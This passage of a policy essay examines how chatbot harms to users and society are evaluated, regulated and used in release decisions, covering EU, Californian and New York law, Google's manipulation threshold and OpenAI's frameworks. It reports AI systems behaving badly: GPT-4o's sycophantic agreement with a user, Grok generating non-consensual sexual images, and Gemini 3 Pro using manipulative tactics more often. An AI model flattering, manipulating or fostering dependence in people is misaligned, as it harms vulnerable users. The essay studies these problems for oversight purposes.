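A 10% tolerance is far too loose for rare, serious harm. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for samples with no observed cases, a developer who wanted to limit new kinds of failure to one session in 100,000 would need about 300,000 consecutive sessions without one. The method also gives every new kind of failure the same weight, whether it is clumsy code or a false statement to the police.

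More importantly, the test sessions must resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the developer can calculate, and someone has to recognise each failure. Tests with short conversations would not have ruled out failures in a month-long one like Brooks's. A grader that treated constant agreement as good service would have counted ChatGPT's replies to him as successes.

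## What laws require and who should evaluate what

When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, no law required the company to test for sycophancy or find out how the update affected users. Since then, rules for advanced models and companion chatbots have taken effect in the European Union, California and New York. Most of them require companies to test models or install safeguards. Few require anyone to measure effects on users, and hardly any require measuring effects on society.

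### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Since August 2025 these providers have had to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

"Systemic risk" is a legal term for large-scale harm that a very capable model could cause. It does not correspond to the systemic impact layer. For example, a laboratory test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon counts as assessing systemic risk, although it does not measure effects on society.

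Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but providers that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to the human interaction layer, but the Code uses the term for strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This describes a covert political campaign well, but not one person's growing dependence on a chatbot. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health and, as ALLAI (2025) notes, to societal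 wellbeing. A company could treat emotional dependence as one of these, but the Code does not name it.

The Code requires signatories to run "state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model can do in a given setting, such as use tools. The "and/or" appears to let a company test what a model can do and tends to do without measuring its effect on people. That would be a weak test of manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's propensity to manipulate did not consistently predict how effective its manipulation was. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could argue that experiments with people are now the state of the art for this risk. The Code lists human uplift studies among its example methods and suggests surveys and interviews about how models affect people,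 including vulnerable groups.

The Code also requires companies to monitor their models after release. A company that runs products on its own model must monitor the model inside those products. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy.

A signatory that learns its model was involved in a death has 10 days to report it, or 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The deadlines also apply when the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI about severe psychological harm before these duties took effect in August 2025. A similar email today might trigger a report. The rule suits a crisis better than dependence that builds over a year, because there is no obvious day when the reporting period should begin.

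### The July 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, stresses that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The delay has little effect on ordinary chatbots, because people confiding in a chatbot does not by itself make it high-risk.

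The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. A provider can hardly demonstrate that without testing, so the ban indirectly calls for the kind of capability test that would probably have caught Grok's images.

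The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act on such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will.

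When an AI system is, or is embedded in, a very large online platform or search engine, supervisors start with the risk assessments and audits that another law, the Digital Services Act, already requires. Companies must assess each year how their service affects elections, public health, children and users' mental wellbeing, and pay for an independent audit. No other current law comes as close to requiring systemic impact evaluation. But these requirements apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated, and a company can base its assessment on argument and existing research instead of new measurements.

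In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X, the social network that hosts Grok, had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. Such an investigation can obtain internal documents, which could show whether a company failed to test for a problem or tested for it and ignored the result.

### State laws in the US

American state legislatures introduced around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026). The California and New York laws below date from 2025 and are described as enacted.

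California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This definition may include some general assistants. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

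Besides these safeguards, SB 243 contains a small duty to measure. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. If 100,000 users express suicidal thoughts and the chatbot detects 60% of them, it makes 60,000 referrals. If 120,000 users do so the next year and it detects only 50%, the count is the same, even though more people are in distress and the chatbot detects a smaller share of them. The count also doesn't show whether anyone contacted the service.

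SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers of California's most advanced models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers choose their own tests but face penalties if they break their own framework.

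SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot making a million people slightly lonelier would not be a single incident, nor would AI gradually reducing hiring. The law therefore supports capability evaluation but leaves out most of the harm that evaluation at the other two layers was meant to find.

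New York has similar laws. Its companion chatbot law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a person. It does not require operators to report any measurements. The state's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

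### US federal practice and the UK

The main federal safety check on chatbots' psychological effects is the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical products. The agency looks at what a manufacturer intends a product to do, so a company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may have to prove that it is safe and effective, while a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot does not, even if people regularly talk to it about their depression. The American Psychological Association (2025) warns that regulation does not address this gap between what companies design chatbots for and how people use them.

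In UC Irvine's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), the psychologist Stephen Schueller describes companies that tried to follow the medical route and "do right in the regulatory pathway" but could not, because it did not suit products like theirs. A company can avoid that route by marketing its product as general wellness, but users then have less evidence about the product.

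In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders sought information about existing practices and did not create a lasting duty to test.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with developers. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those that let users share what they generate with other users. Providers of these chatbots must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk of harm to children.

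| Rule | Layer it mainly reaches | What it demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, advanced models | Capability, some human interaction | Evaluation, monitoring, incident reports | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Human interaction, systemic impact | Yearly risk assessment and audit | Four months after designation |
| California SB 243 | Human interaction | Safeguards; counts of crisis referrals | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
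| California SB 53 | Capability | Published framework and assessments, incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Human interaction | Safeguards | November 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Capability | Similar to SB 53 | January 2027 |
| US medical product rules | Human interaction | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, for products sold as treatment | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Human interaction | Risk assessments for some chatbots | 2025 |

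### A division of work by layer

Weidinger and colleagues proposed giving primary responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. Model developers would evaluate capabilities because they know most about what they are building and can change it. Companies that build applications would evaluate human interaction because they adapt the model to a specific use, add their own filters and see how customers behave. Governments, civic groups and other third parties would evaluate systemic impact because they have specialist knowledge of fields such as public health, access to public statistics and reason to watch a problem for many years.

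The proposal allowed these assignments to overlap. Outside auditors could also test capabilities, and public bodies could study human interaction where the stakes are high. The proposal also acknowledged that one organisation often builds both the model and the application.

That overlap is now normal for the largest chatbots. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each build a model and run the main product that uses it, so the proposal assigns two of the three layers to the same company. Combining the roles can make problems easier to fix. When Anthropic found that two models had become worse at some conversations about self-harm, it could correct most of the problem with new instructions in its own application. But the scheme then lacks a second organisation that has its own reasons to check the first one's work.

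The original division still applies when a smaller company builds a companion app on another company's model. The weakness in this case is that the model developer may not know how the app's instructions change the model's behaviour, and the app company may be unable to afford a trial. EU supervision is divided the same way, with the AI Office overseeing the model and a national authority usually overseeing the app.

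Weidinger and colleagues wanted third parties to lead the evaluation of systemic impact, but recognised that application developers hold usage records that could support it. For example, a health ministry can count hospital admissions for psychosis, and a chatbot company knows how long each person talked, but neither can tell which patients had been talking to a chatbot for eight hours a day.

Outsiders can do a great deal of capability evaluation without help, but very little human interaction evaluation. Researchers at Stanford needed only access to commercial chatbots to run tens of thousands of tests on them. To study people who had been harmed, they had chat logs from only 19 volunteers. OpenAI, by contrast, could estimate from its own records that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal intent.

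### Who should do the work and who should pay

Developers have the strongest practical case for doing the evaluations. They can test a model before anyone else has it, compare the results with real use and fix what they find. Making them pay also puts the cost on the company that profits from the product, as with drug trials. Some information is available only from developers. Reuel and colleagues' examples are the origin of training data, the labour of content moderators, costs and infrastructure.

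The objection concerns incentives more than competence. Critics argued in Psychiatric Times (2025) that making chatbots safe for psychiatric patients would take considerable resources and conflict with companies' aim of increasing profit. Scores in Reuel and colleagues' study also showed that developers disclose less detail about their models' social effects than outside evaluators do. Even an honest company can make its product look safer through its choices about what to study and publish.

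Supporters of independent evaluation want to take those choices away from the company. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. The definition is demanding, but signatories still write the criteria for selecting evaluators for monitoring after release. An evaluator who hopes to be selected again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by charging developers a fee to fund the evaluations and choosing the evaluators itself.

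Independent evaluators can still lack the information they need, however. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that the apps were often no safer than general chatbots, and that apps involving licensed professionals were safer. No company had to approve this work, and the comparison is useful to parents. But the researchers tested only the apps' replies, which is capability evaluation, and could not observe how the apps affected teenagers who used them. A developer with usage records could study those effects but might have less reason to publish the results.

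For these reasons, Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure by developers and stronger independent evaluation, with shared infrastructure to combine outside results. Disclosure and independent evaluation depend on each other, since outsiders cannot check a figure that the company never reports.

### Measuring effects on society

Governments are best suited to measure society-wide effects because no single company has a reason to measure the combined effects of many chatbots. Statistical agencies already survey employment, health and education every year, and they could add questions about chatbot use at modest cost. Many of these surveys began long before chatbots existed, so agencies have baseline data that no developer can recreate.

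Governments also have interests, and ministers who have promoted AI as a source of growth may not welcome evidence that it harms employment. A legally independent statistical agency is better protected from political pressure than a ministry. Survey answers can also be unreliable, because people are poor at remembering how long they spent with a chatbot and may conceal how they use it.

Researchers would get better evidence by matching people's chat use to their health or employment records, with their consent, much as Phang and colleagues matched ChatGPT labels to survey answers. A sample of only those who consent would be less representative, but researchers could still observe outcomes that neither the company nor the government can see alone.

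### Access for researchers

Outside researchers need access to a system and protection from lawsuits for examining it. A company's terms of service may prohibit automated testing, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, including its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can withhold this access if its model qualifies as similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public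 or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This substantially protects work on the capability layer. It helps less with studying human interaction, because it gives researchers access to the model but not to the conversations people have had with it. The Code encourages signatories to support scientific studies of a model's effects, but only as one example of how they might monitor it. The protection also appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so a student who investigates a chatbot through an ordinary account may still be at risk.

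Testers can face criminal as well as contractual liability. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does. The recitals to the EU's 2026 amendment state that the new ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. In a country without such a defence, a company's promise would not protect testers from prosecution.

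Companies have a good reason not to hand over conversations, which can contain some of the most private things people have written. Researchers can work around this in several ways, each with a drawback. Users can donate their own logs, as Brooks and the 19 people in the Stanford research did, but people who have been harmed are more likely to volunteer. A company can run the researchers' classifiers and return only totals, but the researchers must trust it to run them correctly. Approved researchers can also work on the records in a secure facility. The Digital Services Act already lets researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to society, and extending it to every large chatbot would fill much of the present gap in access.

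### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

Outsiders can still organise without such access. In February, Fairplay (2026), which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced that it was helping to launch the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. Zak Stein, a psychologist, founded it with support from the University of North Carolina, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. The coalition later dropped "Harms" from its name.

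The group held its first conference at UNC on 19 and 20 October 2026 (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026) reported that lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended alongside psychologists. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities.

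Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness, thinking and learning, social relationships, emotion and identity, overreliance, information, and child development. Most of these belong to the human interaction layer, although information could extend to public knowledge. Participants also planned shared research infrastructure, a continually updated literature review, and joint work on safety tests. Shared infrastructure could help considerably, because the trials described earlier used different measures of loneliness and attachment and are hard to compare.

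The coalition has begun collecting its own data. It invites adults to describe anonymously any significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships they have noticed in themselves or someone they know after prolonged use of AI. Like incident reports, these accounts can help identify what to test for, but not how common a harm is. The collection also doesn't include first-hand accounts from children, although children are one of the coalition's priorities.

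Mitch Prinstein, the UNC psychologist who helped convene the conference, has also surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state. SmarterArticles reports that over half used chatbots, and that two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A chatbot company could not easily obtain this useful information, because the survey includes children who do not use its product. The survey does not show that chatbots caused the preference.

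The coalition is independent of AI companies but not neutral about them. It describes its literature review as an effort "to bridge research and advocacy", and several of its backers campaign for stricter laws. An advocacy group can fund good research, as OpenAI did with MIT. Both kinds of research warrant the same checks, including whether the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and would have published a finding of no harm.

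### Duties that fall to no one

Nobody is required to track how users fare over time. Companies report incidents they become aware of, and California will count referrals to crisis services, but a person who gradually gives up their friends for a chatbot may never generate a report. In January 2026 a World Health Organization workshop recommended, according to SmarterArticles, tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence and including mental health in impact assessments of AI, but the recommendation isn't binding on companies or governments.

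No one is assigned to evaluate the combined effect of many models on society, either. The Code requires each signatory to assess the risks of its own model, and the Digital Services Act requires each platform to assess its own service. Statistical agencies could add up the effects, but none of the laws described here instructs them to.

Companion apps from small companies mostly go unmeasured. If a company builds an app on a modest open model, neither the EU's rules for the most advanced models nor SB 53 applies. In California, SB 243 would still require safeguards and a yearly count of referrals, but it would not require a study of whether users became dependent.

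No one has to check the figures that developers choose to publish, such as OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or emotional attachment. The AI Office can demand information, and auditors under the Digital Services Act might examine the data behind such figures, but neither has a routine duty to recalculate them.

No rule described here specifically requires a company to assess how changing or withdrawing a companion chatbot affects users who are attached to it. Replika's users learned of such a change only when their chatbot stopped responding as before. The company knew the date of the update in advance, so it could have surveyed a sample of users before and after.

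## Using human and societal evidence to decide on release

Few of these laws specify a result that would stop a release, so developers set most release thresholds themselves. To settle a decision, a threshold needs:

1. a defined harm, such as worse emotional health after a month of use
2. a valid measure of that harm
3. a comparison, such as the previous model or no chatbot at all
4. a margin, meaning the largest difference the developer will accept
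5. a rule for results too uncertain to fall clearly on one side of the margin
6. a result that arrives before the decision
7. someone who is bound to act on it

Tests of a model's output can meet these conditions fairly easily. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro met Google's launch thresholds for child safety, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Thresholds that depend on experiments with people are rarer, and Google's threshold for harmful manipulation is one of the best documented.

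### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to signal that a model may soon reach the critical level.

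Two months later Google applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which 610 people in the UK either read cards or talked to a persuasive chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues later reported a larger study that used the same method. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both influenced people significantly more than the cards did on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and was acceptable to release.

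Human evidence therefore informed a release decision in time. But the report does not give the value of the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it.

The comparison between the two models is also imprecise. Only 421 participants talked to a chatbot. Even with that many per model, the difference would have had to be at least about 10 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if half of people show the outcome being measured. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller increase in manipulative power.

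Google's rule is to take precautions when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. For a time, it could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis indicated that the model fell short of the level. Google judged that the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the rule.

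Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help someone reach a decision. This did not affect the outcome, because Google relies mainly on how often manipulation succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures whether models will try to persuade people on conspiracy theories and harmful subjects. It also found that Gemini had become worse, while GPT and Claude had improved. Google's rule is defensible for a threshold about severe misuse, but it gives no weight to failed attempts, so a model can manipulate more often and still pass if it does not succeed more often.

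### What has changed since Gemini 3 Pro

In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, compared with people who did not use AI. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. But in Akbulut and colleagues' larger set of experiments, Gemini 3 Pro had an odds ratio of 4.76 on one finance outcome. If the threshold lies between 3.6 and 4.76, the choice of experiment determines whether the model triggers an alert.

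An odds ratio is also an awkward basis for a threshold, because a value of 3.6 could mean that the share of people who change their minds rises from 5% to 16%, or from 50% to 78%. Google would need to use the same cards for each model.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls the manipulation level "exploratory". It adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons, automated AI research and loss of control over a model, but not manipulation. Neither tier covers a person's growing dependence on a chatbot, since the manipulation level concerns large-scale misuse.

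The framework leaves Google considerable discretion. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it to be far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. This can be reasonable if the threshold was too low to be useful, but a threshold that can be changed after the result is known is a weak constraint. A model that does reach the critical level can still be released if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the framework does not identify who makes that decision. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, but a company is unlikely to break one that gives it this much discretion.

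Google has continued to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) spends about 11 pages on whether the model reached the manipulation level, more than on the equivalent question for weapons or hacking. However, its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only weapons and hacking.

Other developers also assess the risk. Anthropic has its own threshold for harmful manipulation, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities xAI tests.

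### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a similar threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks and barred the release of any model still rated "high" after safeguards. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI therefore rated its persuasion risk "medium", which allowed the release.

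In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

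These criteria fit persuasion badly. A propaganda campaign usually works slowly, its effects are hard to express in deaths or dollars, and a company may be able to stop it partway. For the same reasons, the criteria also exclude most of the harm at the human interaction and systemic impact layers, which tends to be gradual.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this ability has not carried over from studies to the real world.

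If Tadepalli is right, looking for actual misuse may be more informative than running another experiment. But a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice, and investigations after release can't inform the decision to release. OpenAI replaced a limit that could have stopped a launch with monitoring that can only reduce harm after release.

### Whether such evidence has stopped a release

Weeks after dropping persuasion, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. The promise in effect commits OpenAI's own managers to act, but because it sets no threshold, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company has kept it.

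OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 despite its worse score in simulated conversations about self-harm, after seeing no such decline in conversations with real users. This was a better reason to proceed than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the evidence from users concerned the quality of the replies rather than whether people liked them. Still, OpenAI again gave more weight to a favourable result from users than to a warning from testers.

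Companies have changed releases for related reasons:

- In February 2025 OpenAI offered its deep research model in ChatGPT but not to outside developers, because it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It made the model available to them that June.
- OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after a few days of public use.
- In August 2025 it gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, days after GPT-5 had replaced it, because many had protested.
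- Anthropic changed the instructions for its chat service after tests showed that two new models had become worse at some conversations about self-harm.

In none of these cases did a developer set a threshold for effects on people, measure those effects before launch and hold a model back because it failed. Deep research comes closest, but the developer's reason for caution was doubt about the test rather than a bad result. The changes to GPT-4o came after release, and Anthropic acted on tests of the model's replies rather than effects on people. The return of GPT-4o also shows that users' attachment can work against caution, since a company may respond to protests by restoring a product people depend on.

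There appears to be no public example of a company setting a threshold, finding that a model crossed it, and delaying the release as a result. Companies seldom announce that they have postponed a model, so some delays may have gone unreported.

### Choosing a margin

The steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how much a release decision can depend on the margin, the largest loss a developer will tolerate. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people given relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of a model had a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (SD). Suppose a developer wants to release the relationship-seeking version, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies above the margin. The table applies three such rules to this result and to the trial's comparison of emotional with political conversations.

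| Comparison | 95% interval | Tolerates a loss of 0.04 SD | Tolerates 0.10 SD | Tolerates 0.12 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | −0.05 to 0.05 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Emotional or political topics | −0.11 to −0.01 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The relationship-seeking model fails the strictest rule (0.04 SD) even though the best estimate of its effect is zero, because the trial cannot exclude a loss of 0.05 SD. If the true effect is zero, the model would have an 80% chance of passing in a trial of about 5,800 people, compared with the 1,820 who completed this one. Emotional conversations left people significantly worse off than political ones, but they pass the loosest rule because the trial excludes a harm as large as that rule's margin.

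No calculation can show which margin is right. A loss of 0.10 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional health to about the 46th, and a loss of 0.04 SD would move them to about the 48th. Some people would consider either change trivial, while others would object to any loss from a product that people use for comfort. A developer gains from a wide margin while users bear the harm, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the margin before the results are known.

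An average can also hide severe harm. If one user in 1,000 declined by 2 SD and nobody else changed, average emotional health would fall by only 0.002 SD, and the model would pass every rule in the table. With 800 million users, 800,000 people would be harmed this severely. A release rule therefore needs a separate limit for serious harm, but trials of this size are too small to show whether a model meets it.

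The choice of which harm to measure can affect a release decision as much as the margin. Kirk and colleagues estimated that combining a relationship-seeking model with emotional conversations produced one additional person with signs of dependency for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding model and political conversations. A developer that allowed at most one additional person in 50 would reject the combination. However, the measure of dependency is rough.

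### Evidence about society

Societal effects are a poor basis for a simple yes-or-no decision on release, because the evidence mostly arrives after release and can seldom be traced to one model. Withholding a model may also change little if people can use a rival instead. Google's framework similarly treats the added risk of misuse as likely to be low if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could approve its own model while the models' combined effect on society grew.

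One exception is the effect on the developer itself. One of Google's critical levels is reached when AI has substantially sped up AI development compared with its historical pace. Google can measure this institutional effect because it occurs within Google. The report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, though some parts of the work are becoming automated. No developer has comparable data on the hospitals, schools and firms that use its models.

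Evidence about society is more useful when a developer has choices other than release and refusal, such as release with conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's persuasive advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. A company worried about elections could therefore limit the length of a chatbot's political messages instead of withholding the model, although this might also make honest answers less informative.

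A developer can also release a model in stages. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. A developer concerned about employment could similarly begin with a few large employers that agree to share their hiring records, and expand only if junior hiring does not fall. Those employers would not represent the whole economy, but the developer would have some evidence about hiring before millions of people had access.

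A developer can also commit in advance to withdraw a model if it crosses a set threshold. Suppose OpenAI had promised to restore GPT-5.2 if its successor encouraged emotional reliance twice as often. GPT-5.2 did so in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies, so the threshold would have been 25.2. GPT-5.4's rate was 32.1 in its second and third weeks, so OpenAI would have withdrawn it within a month. Because these rates also change while a single model is in use, OpenAI would need to keep some users on the old model and compare the two over the same weeks.

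Triggers work less well for slow effects than for a chatbot's outputs, which a company can count every day. By the time employment figures showed a clear decline, firms might have reorganised around the technology, and withdrawing the model would not bring the jobs back. Early indicators such as entry-level job postings would give earlier warning, but also more false alarms.

### The comparison with medicines

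Medicine already combines a decision before sale with evidence collected afterwards. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues present it as a model for AI. The usual stages have rough counterparts in the evaluation of chatbots:

| Stage | Medicine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Laboratory and animal tests | Capability evaluation |
| Phase 1 | Dozens of people; dose and common side effects | Short experiments |
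| Phase 2 | Often hundreds of patients; early signs of benefit | Trials lasting several weeks |
| Phase 3 | Often thousands of patients; comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | Large randomised comparison with the previous model |
| After approval | Reports of side effects and further studies | Monitoring and incident reports |

Each stage limits how many people face a risk that nobody yet understands. Approval is also provisional, because regulators do not expect a trial of a few thousand patients to reveal a very rare side effect. They keep collecting reports and can add a warning, restrict a drug or withdraw it. Developers could treat a release as provisional too, since detecting rare harm from a chatbot would require impractically large trials.

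Evidence collected after release can also improve testing before release. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of medical device incidents revealed failures linked to race. These findings influenced official guidance on who should take part in testing before sale. Monitoring chatbots could similarly show which users are missing from trials, such as people with a history of psychosis.

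The comparison with drug trials fails in several respects. A drug's composition stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may replace a chatbot's model before a month-long trial is over. A regulator weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease. Chatbots are deliberately open-ended, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, so the same model may write software for one person and console another after a death. This makes it unclear which benefit an evaluator should weigh against a given harm. People's relationships with chatbots also develop over time in ways that have no close parallel in drug treatment.

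In most countries a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually decides for itself whether to release it. Doctors can notice and report a drug's side effects, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot alone may have nobody watching for signs of harm. Most drugs mainly affect the people who take them, but a chatbot can also change the job prospects of people who have never used it, so a trial that compares users with non-users would miss part of its effect.

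Chatbots can be withdrawn faster than drugs. OpenAI began reversing its sycophantic update within days, sooner than anyone could collect a drug from pharmacies and homes. But sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm, as Replika's users found. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually for this reason. A developer could similarly announce a change early and let attached users keep the old version for a while, provided that version is not the source of the danger.
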